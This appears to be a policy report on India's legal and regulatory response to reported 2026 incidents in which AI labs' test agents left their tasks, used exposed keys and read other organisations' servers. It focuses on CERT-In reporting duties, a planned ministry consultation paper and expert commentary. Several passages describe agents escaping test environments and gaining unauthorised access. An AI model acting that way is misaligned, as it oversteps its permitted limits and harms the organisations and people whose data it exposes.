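In a hypothetical case, a foreign lab with no office in India sells chatbot subscriptions there. On 1 October 2026, one of its agents uses an exposed key to read customer records on an Indian retailer's server in Mumbai. The retailer does not notice. At 10:00 Indian time on 30 November, 60 days later, an employee of the lab reads the agent's transcript and realises what happened.

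| Who tells whom | Deadline | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Lab tells CERT-In | 16:00 on 30 November | Disputed. The wording of the 2022 Directions and the FAQs support a duty, but it is unsettled whether they bind a foreign intruder. |
| Lab tells the retailer | None | No binding duty. The October advisory asks labs to do so promptly. |
| CERT-In tells the retailer | None | The FAQs say that CERT-In coordinates with affected entities, but the Directions set no deadline for this. |
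| Retailer tells CERT-In | Six hours after it hears of the breach | Clear duty under the Directions. |
| Retailer tells the Data Protection Board and its customers | None | No duty under the DPDP Act until 13 May 2027. |
| Lab tells the Board or the customers | None | No duty now, and probably none after May 2027. |

The lab could meet even the strictest version of its legal duty by reporting to CERT-In by 16:00 and telling nobody else. The retailer's key would stay exposed until CERT-In passed on the warning. The Directions make CERT-In the only recipient of a report. That works well enough when the victim reports, but when the report comes from the lab behind the intrusion, the victim has no right to receive it, even though it needs the information most.

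Suppose the lab also emails the retailer at 15:00 on 2 December. The retailer then has until 21:00 that day to report to CERT-In, even though the lab has already reported, because one company's report does not fulfil another's duty. The victim therefore has a certain deadline, while the deadline for the lab that broke into its system is arguable. The retailer can at least investigate if it has followed the 180-day rule, because its logs from 1 October will be kept until 30 March 2027.

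A victim in a regulated industry may also have to report to other regulators. A stockbroker, for example, would have to tell both its stock exchange and the securities regulator, SEBI, within six hours, the same deadline as for reports to CERT-In, according to Chambers.

If the lab decides to stay silent, the retailer breaks no reporting rule, because it has noticed nothing and nobody has told it. CERT-In has no reason to ask questions. The lab's silence might be a deliberate offence under section 70B, but the evidence would be in the lab's own files.

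The retailer's customers would fare better if the same thing happened later in 2027. Suppose the agent reads the records on 1 June, the lab finds out on 31 July, and it tells the retailer at 09:00 on 2 August. The retailer must then inform the Board and every affected customer without delay, and send the Board a detailed report by 09:00 on 5 August. But the customers still depend on the lab to tell the retailer, because the retailer's duty begins only when it becomes aware of the breach.

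If a break-in happened on 1 April 2027 and the lab discovered it on 31 May, the retailer should probably notify its customers. The duty under Rule 7 arises when the retailer becomes aware of a breach, which in this case would be after the rule takes effect on 13 May. The retailer could object that the event was not a reportable breach under the law when it happened, and the rule does not address that objection.

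## What are officials reported to be considering?

After the October advisory, Indian officials were reportedly assessing formal disclosure mechanisms for global AI research organisations. They would have good reason to, since a foreign lab can argue that the existing reporting duty does not apply to it. The original account has not been traced, so its date and exact wording are unknown, and it is unclear whether any official spoke under their own name. With sourcing this weak, the report suggests only that some officials may have been discussing the idea. The government does not appear to have published a draft direction, rule or bill on the subject.

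### What officials have said openly

In its advisory, CERT-In asked labs to promptly notify it and the affected organisations. The request might be a first step towards compulsory reporting, or CERT-In might have been satisfied with how the labs had behaved and wanted them to continue.

Senior figures at MeitY discussed AI risks in July, before the Indian cases became public. Kumar (2026) reported in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* that S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said existing laws had dealt with the first problems AI raised but India might need dedicated legislation as the risks evolved. An AI law could contain a disclosure rule, but the concerns behind the idea included deepfakes as well as cyber threats, and a law that addressed only deepfakes would not cover test agents.

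On 30 July, the junior IT minister Jitin Prasada told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that AI could increase cyber risks by automating reconnaissance and speeding up the exploitation of software flaws. *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (ANI, 2026) lists measures including AI systems that detect malicious web domains, a certification programme for security staff, and exercises with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations. These measures could help an Indian company defend itself against a lab's test agent, but the government would not learn from them what had happened in the lab's tests.

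Unnamed IT ministry sources discussed AI regulation at some length with reporters on 3 November, less than three weeks after the advisory. The news agency PTI's story, published in Free Press Journal as *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, does not mention requiring labs to report. This is slight evidence that no plan for such a requirement is far along. But the conversation was mainly about CERT-In's use of an Anthropic model and new rules for telecoms, so the subject may not have come up.

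On regulation in general, the sources wanted regulators of particular industries to take the lead, with tighter rules where the risks were greater, because "if MeitY gets tight, it affects everyone". They were responding to a draft framework from the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI). It would require telecom companies to adopt board-approved AI policies, set up safety committees and report serious AI-related incidents to the regulator.

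TRAI has a written draft proposal for incident reporting, while the mechanism for labs is only rumoured. The draft would make telecom companies responsible for reporting, but they can't report an intrusion they haven't noticed.

An industry-by-industry approach would also work poorly for labs. A phone company knows its regulator, but a test agent on the open internet might reach a hospital in one run and a stockbroker in the next. If each regulator wrote its own rule for labs, a lab would have to work out which industry its agent had entered before it knew whom to tell or how quickly. A general duty to report to CERT-In would avoid this, but it would require the kind of economy-wide rule the sources were reluctant to see MeitY make.

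### Agreement, guideline, direction or law

The formal disclosure mechanism that officials are reported to be considering could be either a voluntary reporting channel or a legal requirement. For a voluntary channel, CERT-In might publish a reporting form for labs and the address of a team that handles only these reports. Labs would no longer have to find the right official, but they could still choose not to report. Under a disclosure rule, failing to report would be unlawful.

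If officials chose an agreement, CERT-In and each lab would decide together what the lab must report and when. A foreign lab's consent would avoid much of the doubt about whether Indian law applies to it. But an agreement binds only those who sign it, and the labs most willing to sign would probably be the ones that already disclose incidents. A lab that broke the agreement might lose CERT-In's goodwill, or face a claim for breach of contract if the agreement allowed one, but it would not automatically commit an offence.

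CERT-In could instead issue guidelines. It has already done so in 2026 for foreign as well as Indian companies, addressing "all global / domestic" equipment makers and technology providers, including software vendors and cloud companies. It describes them as "compliance guidelines / recommendations", which leaves suppliers unsure whether they have to comply. CERT-In could quickly publish a similar document for labs that sets out what a report should contain, but this would give it little more power over an unwilling lab than the October advisory does.

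A binding direction under section 70B would be stronger. CERT-In gave companies 60 days' notice of its 2022 Directions and did not need a new Act of Parliament, so it could probably impose a new duty within months. The direction could explicitly require companies to report intrusions by their own agents, which would remove much of the current doubt about whether the duty covers the company whose agent broke in. It could not settle how far the Information Technology Act applies abroad, because a direction cannot extend the Act that authorises it.

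Parliament could settle both points in a new law and spare reporting labs some of the legal consequences. This would take much longer. Even the consultation paper on AI regulation, which the IT minister promised on 8 October to release within a month, was still delayed on 6 December, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

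### Who would count as a research organisation?

The reported proposal concerns "global AI research organisations", whereas CERT-In refers to "AI model providers" in its advisory, a term that covers a different set of organisations. The original account is missing, so the difference may come from a reporter's paraphrase rather than a choice by officials. A rule would still have to define which organisations it covers, and several of those involved in the 2026 tests would fit one description better than the other.

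| Organisation | AI model provider? | Global AI research organisation? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or Anthropic, which build models and test them | Yes | Yes, on an ordinary reading |
| Irregular, which supplied the test environment for Anthropic's exercises | Not in that role | Arguable |
| The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested an Anthropic model | Not in that role | Probably, if the term includes government bodies |
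| An Indian company that trains and tests its own model | Yes | No, if "global" means foreign |
| A bank that runs a purchased AI agent on its own tasks | No | No |

AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 shows why the definition matters. A duty on model providers alone would fall on Anthropic, which made the model but might not learn of an incident until AISI told it. A duty on whoever runs the agent would fall on AISI, a foreign government body that Indian authorities would find very hard to penalise.

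Limiting the rule to foreign organisations would create another gap. An Indian lab's agent can use an exposed key as easily as an American lab's agent can, and CERT-In did not give the nationality of the labs in the October cases. The focus on foreign labs may reflect the fact that the 2022 Directions are already easier to apply to Indian ones, but it is unclear whether the Directions require even an Indian lab to report an intrusion by its own agent.

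### The November audit guidelines

On 4 November, CERT-In issued guidelines for auditing the security of companies' AI systems. The guidelines require government and private organisations to report all AI-related security incidents to CERT-In within six hours, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026).

The guidelines mainly cover how organisations manage the AI they use. Each AI system gets a risk rating of low, moderate, high or critical. The rating depends on how severe an incident is, how independently the model or agent makes decisions, how sensitive and exposed the data are, and whether anyone can undo the damage or recover the data. The rating is linked to how deep, frequent and independent the audits are, and to how much human oversight and documentation the system needs.

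A program that suggests replies to customers would probably get a low risk rating if an employee approved each reply and the program had no access to account records. A lab's test agent with live internet access would probably be rated much higher, because it chooses its own steps and may read personal data, which can't be undone. If labs applied the ratings to their tests, they would have to examine the riskiest ones more closely, which might prevent some intrusions and help labs find others sooner.

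Audits cover nine areas whatever the rating, including accountability, data privacy, bias and the management of risks from models. Organisations must be able to trace changes to training data, settings and prompts. They must also keep logs for 180 days and synchronise the clocks of their AI components. After a break-in by a test agent, synchronised clocks would help an investigator who needed to match a command in the lab's log with a login in the victim's.

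The guidelines would help the victims less. A retailer that left a key in a public code repository might not use AI, so an audit of its AI systems would have nothing to examine. An ordinary security audit would be more likely to find the key.

The six-hour requirement probably doesn't create a new duty for foreign labs. It could cover them if "private" organisations include foreign ones and "AI-related" incidents include break-ins by a company's own agent. But the six-hour deadline and the 180-day log period already appear in the 2022 Directions, so CERT-In may only have been reminding companies of existing duties. In that case, the old uncertainty about foreign labs and intruders remains.

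CERT-In would need clear legal authority to extend the duty. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) notes that the guidelines give no legal provision, no start date and no consequence for organisations that ignore them. Yet CERT-In insists that small companies and startups are not exempt from the requirements for high-risk and critical systems.

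CERT-In's July 2025 guidelines on cybersecurity audits included a section on the agency's authority to issue them and cited section 70B (CERT-In, 2025). The November 2026 guidance has no such section. The omission may have been an oversight, and it does not mean that CERT-In lacked the power to publish guidance. But a lab disputing a penalty would have a good argument that a document with no stated legal basis could not add to its duties under the Directions.

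CERT-In's 2025 guidelines already listed audits of AI systems among the specialised audits, as Mondaq's *What do CERT-In's Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines 2025 mean* shows. This also weakens the case that the November document was a response to the breaches. CERT-In may have sped up or changed its work on AI audits after the labs' reports, but it was working on them well before the October advisory.

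### CERT-In's access to Claude Mythos

The IT ministry sources who spoke on 3 November also said that CERT-In had gained access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model available only to a small group of trusted organisations because of its hacking abilities. They said the agency would first experiment with it to see how it might be useful, and would proceed slowly so that "the cure should not be worse than the problem". According to a summary published with the Free Press Journal article, a senior official said CERT-In was also using limited datasets and working in an isolated environment as precautions.

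This project also grew out of earlier work. *CERT-In AI War Room* (Raj, 2026) reports that CERT-In opened an "AI war room" in July to examine weaknesses in advanced foreign models and strengthen India's own defences. The timing alone is not evidence that the October breaches led to the access, or that Anthropic offered it in return for lenient treatment.

The access could help prevent breaches if CERT-In used Mythos to look for flaws in Indian software, since it might find some before criminals or a lab's agents did. The access would do much less to reveal past breaches, because the evidence is in the labs' own logs. Using a model does not let CERT-In see what the model did in Anthropic's tests, and PTI's story does not indicate that Anthropic agreed to share test records or report incidents as part of the arrangement.

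The arrangement may still make disclosure easier in practice, since staff at Anthropic and CERT-In now have a reason to be in regular contact. But because CERT-In depends on Anthropic for access to a scarce model, it might hesitate to impose an unwelcome duty on the company, although nothing public suggests that this has happened.

CERT-In's experiments could also cause an incident. This should be much less likely in an isolated environment than in AISI's test, where the model had internet access, but the break-ins Anthropic found in July also began on test machines it believed were offline. If a model escaped from a CERT-In test and entered an Indian company's server, the 2022 Directions would require a report to CERT-In, even though CERT-In would already have the evidence.

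## What is the ministry's human-first plan, and where does it stand?

IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said on 8 October 2026 that MeitY would publish a consultation paper on regulating AI within a month and that it would put people first. As of 6 December, the paper is four weeks late, and MeitY does not appear to have announced a new date. Until it comes out, the plan consists of the minister's speeches and a set of guidelines from 2025, when the government still thought India did not need an AI law.

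### The permission rule of March 2024

In April 2023, the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI (Carnegie India, 2024). But on 1 March 2024, MeitY issued an advisory telling online platforms to get explicit permission before offering "untested or unreliable" AI models to users in India. It gave them 15 days to report on what they had done to comply.

The ministry had not defined "untested", and experts feared that the requirement would stifle startups, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A junior minister then wrote on X that it applied only to large platforms, but his comments did not match the official text, which caused more confusion. On 15 March, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and the status reports. In the new version, the ministry still asked platforms to label the output of unreliable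 models, and it warned of prosecution under existing laws.

Unlike the 2024 rule, which covered permission before release, a disclosure rule would cover reports after an incident. But officials could repeat the 2024 mistake by telling labs to report "agent incidents" without defining the term or citing a clear legal power.

### What the 2025 guidelines proposed

MeitY released its India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) wrongly places the release in 2026, perhaps because the government promoted the guidelines again at an international AI summit that February.

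MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". The guidelines said existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime could address many of the risks if the authorities enforced them promptly. Industry regulators would govern how companies used AI, and the government would generally not regulate the underlying technology. Companies would start with voluntary measures, some of which regulators might later make compulsory. One of the seven guiding principles is "Innovation over Restraint", which favours responsible innovation over caution when other things are equal.

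This approach works poorly for foreign labs because they have no obvious industry regulator in India. But the committee wanted the government to collect reports of AI incidents. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary published on 15 February, describes a "national, federated" reporting mechanism that would track harms and inform oversight. "Federated" presumably means that several bodies would collect reports and share them through a national system. The committee also listed loss of control over AI systems among the risks and recommended compulsory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors.

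Under the action plan, the government would prepare for an incident database in the short term. In the medium term, it would get the database running and might also amend existing laws. In the long term, it would adopt new laws to deal with emerging risks and capabilities. The officials who began talking about a new law in mid-2026 were therefore bringing forward the last stage of the plan.

An incident database would also serve a different purpose from urgent reporting to CERT-In. If several labs reported that their agents had found keys in public code repositories, the database could help officials see the pattern and decide which precautions to recommend. But a company whose key was exposed would not necessarily learn the same day that it needed to change it. It is also unclear from the summary whether reporting would be mandatory, so the proposal could yield useful voluntary reports without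 closing the gap that the Indian cases revealed.

### From "not needed" to "may need"

On 19 December 2025, six weeks after releasing the guidelines, the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that India did not need a single AI law for all sectors at that stage (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). IT secretary S. Krishnan took a similar position at the time but kept the option of regulation open. He said the government would not remain a passive observer if AI caused harm (Storyboard18, *India unlikely to rush new AI regulations*).

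Vaishnaw went further on 11 June 2026, telling the news agency PTI that India needed a new AI law because the world had changed greatly with AI since 2000, when Parliament passed the Information Technology Act. Nadkarni (2026), in her IAPP column *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, wrote that this seemed to contradict the government's earlier position. She also said the government might put the AI provisions into its long-planned overhaul of the Information Technology Act instead of a separate AI Act.

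Krishnan was more tentative on 3 July. Kumar reported him saying, "We may need to make a new law." He gave no timetable, but said he and Vaishnaw had always intended to look at AI regulation when the time was right, and that "the time is getting right". Six days later, according to Nadkarni's later *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), he said the ministry would open discussions with different groups and begin drafting. He left open what form the regulation would take and how it would fit with existing laws.

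Neither man pointed to a single event that had changed the ministry's mind. Concern about hacking was probably part of it. Krishnan discussed AI and cybersecurity together at a cybersecurity event. In early June, India's central bank had also given banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of gaps in their defences against cyber risks from the most advanced AI. The 2025 committee had based its advice on the risks it saw at the time, so officials could change course without admitting the advice had been wrong.

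The ministry still relied on the old law, however. During the parliamentary session that began on 20 July, an MP asked whether chatbot services could claim the legal protection the Information Technology Act gives intermediaries. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that this depended on the service, and that the Act applied whatever technology was involved. The two positions are compatible if a new law only fills gaps in the old one. For example, it could settle whether a foreign lab must report a break-in by its own agent, which the present law leaves in doubt.

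### What Vaishnaw promised on 8 October

Vaishnaw announced the consultation paper in a speech at the Indian launch of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. A consultation paper invites comments on a government's questions or proposals and imposes no duties. Vaishnaw said this one would "form the basis for the regulations on AI" (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*).

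The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) gives the fullest account. Vaishnaw said he would "request the department" to produce a paper focused on safety. His wording suggests that officials had not finished the paper and may not have started it, although Krishnan had spoken of drafting regulation three months earlier. A month was a tight deadline for a document on so many subjects.

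Vaishnaw called "safety related to AI use" the most important point. He discussed deepfakes (realistic but fake images, video or audio) because people were finding them harder to recognise and were being lured into believing and doing the wrong things. The government had already amended its IT rules in February 2026 to require platforms to remove AI-generated content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it.

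The paper would also cover harm to users, including psychological disorders. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* (2026) reports Vaishnaw as saying that people had associated AI with certain disorders and that the consultation would examine the matter. The remaining subjects were cybersecurity, training in new skills, and inclusion, by which he meant that AI should leave no section of society behind.

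The press accounts of the speech contain no draft rules on these subjects. Vaishnaw also discussed plans in the speech to secure computing power for Indian AI developers, including a first tender for 5,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. MeitY is therefore promoting the industry it proposes to regulate, which may make it wary of rules that companies consider burdensome.

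### Human-first, techno-legal and the role of industry

"Human-first" is the label for regulation centred on AI's effects on people. Vaishnaw said that humanity had to be the most important part of the change. The approach resembles the "People First" principle in the 2025 guidelines, which includes the more specific idea that humans should have final control over AI systems as far as possible.

Protecting people's welfare and keeping humans in control of AI could lead to different rules after a break-in. If an agent read a hospital's patient records, a rule meant to protect people might require someone to tell the patients. A rule meant to keep humans in control might require the lab to detect that the agent had strayed from its task and stop the run. The lab could satisfy the second rule without anyone telling the patients. Vaishnaw has endorsed both aims in general terms, but the ministry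 has not explained what either would require of a lab.

In January 2026, Vaishnaw described a "techno-legal" strategy that pairs strong legislation with Indian-made technical tools to create safeguards whose results a court would accept, according to *India adopts 'techno-legal' approach to regulate AI, minister says* (Patel, 2026). For deepfakes, a law might require companies to put a hidden mark in AI-generated video, and software could then check for the mark. The guidelines suggest similar methods for authenticating content, protecting privacy and reducing bias.

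Vaishnaw has held this view since at least October 2025, when he said at a conference that AI could not be regulated "simply by passing a law" (NDTV, *India will have deepfake regulations very soon*, 2025). His later support for an AI law is consistent with this, since a techno-legal approach needs both law and technology.

For labs, the approach could combine a legal duty to report break-ins with technical measures that make them easier to discover and investigate. CERT-In requested some of these measures in its October advisory, including tamper-evident logs and a short-lived identity for each run of an agent. The legal duty is still missing or disputed, and technology could not fully replace it, because a lab with perfect logs could still keep their contents to itself.

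Vaishnaw also said that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility" for cybersecurity, safety, harm to users, psychological disorders and deepfakes. He might have meant that the law should place most duties on companies, which would support a disclosure rule. Or he might have meant that companies should deal with the problems themselves and leave the government a smaller role, which would be compatible with India's current voluntary system. In Aryan's account, industry would have a significant role in implementing the regulations, which suggests that Vaishnaw wanted more than self-regulation.

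It is also unclear which companies he had in mind. In the Indian break-ins, the labs let their agents go beyond their tasks, but the affected organisations had left credentials exposed. The 2025 guidelines recommend dividing liability according to what each company does, how much risk it creates and whether it took proper care. Under that approach, a retailer might be liable for its poor security and the lab for its agent's intrusion.

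### Was the plan a response to the breaches?

Vaishnaw promised the paper a week before CERT-In published the October advisory, so the promise was not a response to it. The ministry began changing its mind about a law even earlier, before OpenAI and Anthropic announced their agents' break-ins.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Vaishnaw says India needs a new AI law. |
| 3 July | Krishnan says India may need a new law. |
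| 9 July | Krishnan says the ministry will begin drafting AI regulation. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models broke into Hugging Face. |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its report on three break-ins by Claude. |
| 8 October | Vaishnaw promises a consultation paper within a month. |
| 15 October | CERT-In publishes the October advisory on break-ins in India. |
| 23 October | Vaishnaw says AI's risks warrant a law and promises the paper in the coming weeks. |
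| 8 November | The original deadline passes. |
| 6 December | Hindustan Times reports that the paper is delayed. |

Vaishnaw could still have known about the Indian cases when he spoke on 8 October, because CERT-In, which is part of his ministry, may already have received the labs' reports. CERT-In has not published the dates of those reports. Even if he knew, he could have promised the paper for other reasons, and he spoke longer about deepfakes than about hacking.

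### The statement of 23 October

Eight days after the October advisory, Vaishnaw told the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation, EconoTimes reports. He said the paper would appear in the "coming weeks", a looser commitment than he had made a fortnight earlier, and that the ministry would seek the views of citizens, companies and experts.

EconoTimes treats the speech as a change in the government's stated position and notes that Vaishnaw did not say what prompted it. The position had changed since December 2025, but he had already called for an AI law in June, so the speech is weak evidence that the breaches changed his mind. They may have made him more confident or the matter more urgent, but he didn't say so in the remarks the press reported.

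Vaishnaw also said that human safety must have the highest priority and that AI must always remain under human control, according to Andhrajyothy's Telugu-language report *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026). The report opens with background on worldwide concern about AI models that break their restrictions and act secretly. It does not attribute this concern to Vaishnaw or mention the Indian break-ins.

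He named banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as industries adopting AI quickly, but proposed no duties for them. He also urged the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. Such an agreement could help India if it covered live tests on the open internet, because many of the labs that run such tests are abroad. He does not appear to have proposed that it include reporting break-ins to the countries where they happen.

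### Why the paper is late

On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that MeitY had attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. The newspaper also linked the timing to global concerns over AI and encryption, which makes data unreadable without the right key. No official appears to have said publicly which developments the ministry meant or how they would change the paper.

The explanation is plausible, because parts of a cybersecurity draft written in October could easily have been out of date by December. For instance, if officials had assumed that encryption would keep stolen files unreadable, they would need different safeguards after seeing evidence that AI could break it. But that change would have little to do with the Indian break-ins, because even strong encryption offers little protection against someone who holds a valid key.

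New models are also a poor reason to postpone a consultation for long. If the ministry waits for the technology to stop changing, it may never publish anything. It could publish its questions now and take later developments into account when it writes the rules.

Disagreement inside the ministry may have contributed, though there is no direct evidence of this. The unnamed ministry sources who preferred to let industry regulators lead spoke on 3 November, less than two weeks after Vaishnaw said that AI's risks warranted a law. A paper could accommodate both views by proposing a short general law and leaving the details to those regulators, but officials would first have to agree on what belonged in the law.

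The paper's delay also holds up the steps that follow publication. The ministry would have to give people time to comment, read the responses and decide what to propose. Even for the 2025 guidelines, which were not binding, one committee wrote a draft for public comment, and a second reviewed the responses and refined the text. A disclosure rule that depended on this process would probably be a long way off, whereas CERT-In could issue a direction sooner.

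### Will the paper cover disclosure by labs?

No minister or official appears to have said publicly that the paper will cover break-ins by AI agents being tested, or whether labs should have to disclose them. The reported discussions about requiring disclosure from global AI research organisations have no known connection to the paper.

There are some reasons to expect the subject to come up in the paper. Vaishnaw included cybersecurity and safety among its topics, and he has said that AI must remain under human control. An agent that leaves its task and reads a company's confidential records raises all three issues. CERT-In's findings are available within the same ministry, and the paper's delay has allowed almost two months since the advisory to include them. The paper could also build on the incident-reporting system that the 2025 committee recommended.

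On the other hand, Vaishnaw said his main concern was safety in the *use* of AI. In the Indian cases, the people whose records the agents read were not using AI, and as far as anyone knows, neither were the affected organisations. A paper could cover every subject on his list by discussing chatbots' effects on their users, fake videos and companies' defences against criminals, without mentioning a lab's duty to report its own agent. Cybersecurity could include that duty, but its presence on the list is only slight evidence that the ministry plans to propose one.

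Even if the paper omits disclosure, an affected organisation, a security researcher or a lab could raise it during the consultation, and the ministry could then address it in the regulations. But the affected organisations are poorly placed to do this, because some may still not know about the break-ins.

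## How have industry, experts and civil society responded?

Indian commentators have argued at length about AI agents, but few have discussed whether labs should have to report break-ins. Much of the argument predates the October advisory. The security executives who commented on the advisory mainly discussed how companies could protect their own networks.

### What security executives said in October

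On 16 October, the day after CERT-In published the advisory, Business Standard quoted four executives, three of them from cybersecurity companies. Rajesh Chhabra, who runs Acronis's business in India and Asia, said an agent with a valid credential could reach customer databases and cloud systems without setting off an alarm.

Chhabra called such intrusions "invisible to any security measures", which is probably too strong. A login at 3 am from an unfamiliar country, followed by a request for every customer record, may look suspicious even if the password is right. Ganesh Iyer, head of Trellix in India, assumed that some systems can detect such misuse when he advised businesses that use AI-powered defences to ask for concrete evidence that theirs can spot misuse of a valid credential.

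Sunil Sharma of Sophos recommended giving each AI agent its own identity and as little access as possible, keeping logs, and separating tests from live systems. Atul Arya, founder of the technology services company Blackstraw, said agents could act freely on low-risk tasks that were easy to undo, but needed human oversight for anything consequential or irreversible. Companies can apply this advice to their own agents, but they could not have applied most of it in the Indian cases because those agents belonged to the labs.

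Acronis, Trellix and Sophos sell security products, so they benefit commercially when companies buy better defences. Their advice may still be good, and it overlaps with CERT-In's recommendations. In their quoted remarks, none of the four executives discussed what labs should have to disclose.

A commentary in The Hindu addressed disclosure much more directly. According to Deshmukh's translation of 20 October, it called on CERT-In to name the companies responsible for every reported intrusion and publish the details, and on the IT ministry to investigate. The newspaper also warned that if the labs had only emailed one agency privately, as first happened in the Australian case, the affected organisations might have no way to learn of the intrusions.

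Naming the labs would help outsiders check their accounts of what happened, but while reporting is voluntary, it could also discourage future reports. A disclosure rule would reduce that problem because labs would have to report even if they expected publicity.

### The argument that began before the advisory

In August and September, Indian commentators reacted to the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced abroad. In *How Rogue AI Agents Could Blindside India* (2026), published by Founding Fuel on 17 August, former banker Anindya Dutta imagined five ways agents could cause serious harm in India. In one, a bank's fraud-detection agent mistakes a real event for an error and starts freezing accounts. Indian institutions had deployed most of the agents in his scenarios, so a rule about foreign labs' tests would not have helped much.

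Dutta also reported that Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor whose cybersecurity evaluation was central to both companies' incidents, did not believe the known cases were the only ones of 2026. CERT-In's announcement two months later was consistent with her suspicion.

On 20 September, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) made the clearest demand for compulsory incident reporting in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*. They also called for independent checks on AI systems and rules that give different users different levels of access. Balaraman Ravindran's support carries some weight because he chaired the committee behind India's 2025 AI guidelines, which relied heavily on voluntary measures. He and Raju had published a discussion paper, *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025), a month before the government released those guidelines.

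Ravindran and Joshi cited the OpenAI case, in which, by their account, agents in a training run gained internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six. OpenAI noticed the agents only when they crashed a server, and needed about two months and Hugging Face's own disclosure to fully understand the incident. Ravindran and Joshi concluded that India needed experts whose daily work was to measure, monitor and inspect AI systems independently.

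Three days later, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) set out two opposing views. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the AI testing company AiEnsured, wanted a regulator "with actual teeth" that could investigate incidents, order fixes and delay the release of an unsafe model. He said lower-risk uses could stay under voluntary standards. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, wanted rules for models to stay voluntary, with binding rules for uses such as hiring, credit and insurance. He argued that India mostly uses other countries' models and that a blanket law could burden startups.

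Mangalwedhe would change his answer if an Indian lab trained a model at the frontier or a system deployed in India caused systemic harm. The October cases fit neither exception well, because they arose in tests and caused no reported systemic harm, so his proposal would leave disclosure of such cases voluntary.

### A safety institute and an Indian framework

Other commentators wanted India to build its own expertise. *The door is open* (Hindustan Times, 18 September 2026) presented legislation as a chance for India to shape AI safety at home and set an example for emerging economies. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (Hindustan Times, 1 October 2026) warned that if India waited, others would define what AI safety meant for the developing world.

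The Indian government set up the IndiaAI Safety Institute to test models and assess risks, but it was still recruiting a director in May, according to Founding Fuel. A working institute could study what a model can do and help CERT-In interpret a lab's report, though it would still depend on labs to share their logs.

The debate became more specific after 29 September, when US President Donald Trump and executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary safety pact. The companies promised internal monitoring, dedicated oversight teams, outside audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026) collected Indian reactions on 4 October. Its account of the pact includes no commitment to notify organisations in other countries.

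Soumen Mandal of the research firm Counterpoint said an Indian commitment should cover tests before deployment, independent audits and reporting of serious problems, and name the people responsible for AI risks. Amit Khanna of the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat wanted assurance that AI would work reliably in Indian languages and cultural contexts. That would help users but has little to do with break-ins. Ganesh Gopalan, head of the Indian AI company Gnani.ai, wanted the same rules for foreign and Indian models because the companies compete for the same customers. That principle would count against a disclosure rule that covered only foreign labs.

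Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026), based on the same interviews, lists large-scale cyberattacks and attacks on critical infrastructure among the main concerns. It also says a commitment should involve academics, civil society and users as well as AI companies. Outsiders would have a practical reason to help design a disclosure rule, because labs and affected organisations may disagree about which incidents are serious, as Anthropic and the Philadelphia police did.

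Pattanaik (2026) argued in *From Guidelines to Law*, published on 30 September, that India should borrow the European Union's risk-based approach, learn from the EU's mistakes, and hold the state to the same standard as business. That last principle, applied to break-ins, would cover government bodies that run agents, including the UK AI Security Institute and CERT-In itself.

Business leaders were still divided in the days before the advisory. On 13 October, Sandip Patel, who heads IBM in India and South Asia, praised India for regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment, according to IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026). The next day, Sunil Mittal, chairman of the telecoms company Bharti Airtel, said it would be "foolish" to wait for an accident before regulating, according to Rediff's *Bharti Airtel Chairman Calls For Urgent AI Regulation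 Before Accidents Occur* (2026). He wanted a global framework like the one for aviation.

### Nasscom, lawyers and groups with no clear position

Nasscom, the main trade association for India's IT industry, welcomed the government's light approach in November 2025. According to *India's AI Breakthrough*, it wanted the government to rely on existing laws and amend them where there were real gaps before considering a general AI law. NextWave AI reports that Nasscom also proposed a single reporting interface for privacy, cybersecurity and safety. This could spare companies from reporting the same break-in separately to several authorities.

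By October 2026, Nasscom's chairman, Srikanth Velamakanni, had called voluntary approaches "necessary but woefully insufficient" in interviews published by Business Standard. He wanted binding rules, including on transparency, and said that strong regulators had made pharmaceuticals and aviation safer without stopping innovation. He runs Fractal, an AI company, so he was asking for regulation of his own industry. It is unclear whether he spoke for Nasscom's members. His view is compatible with Nasscom's earlier one, because a disclosure rule for labs could be a targeted amendment that fills a real gap.

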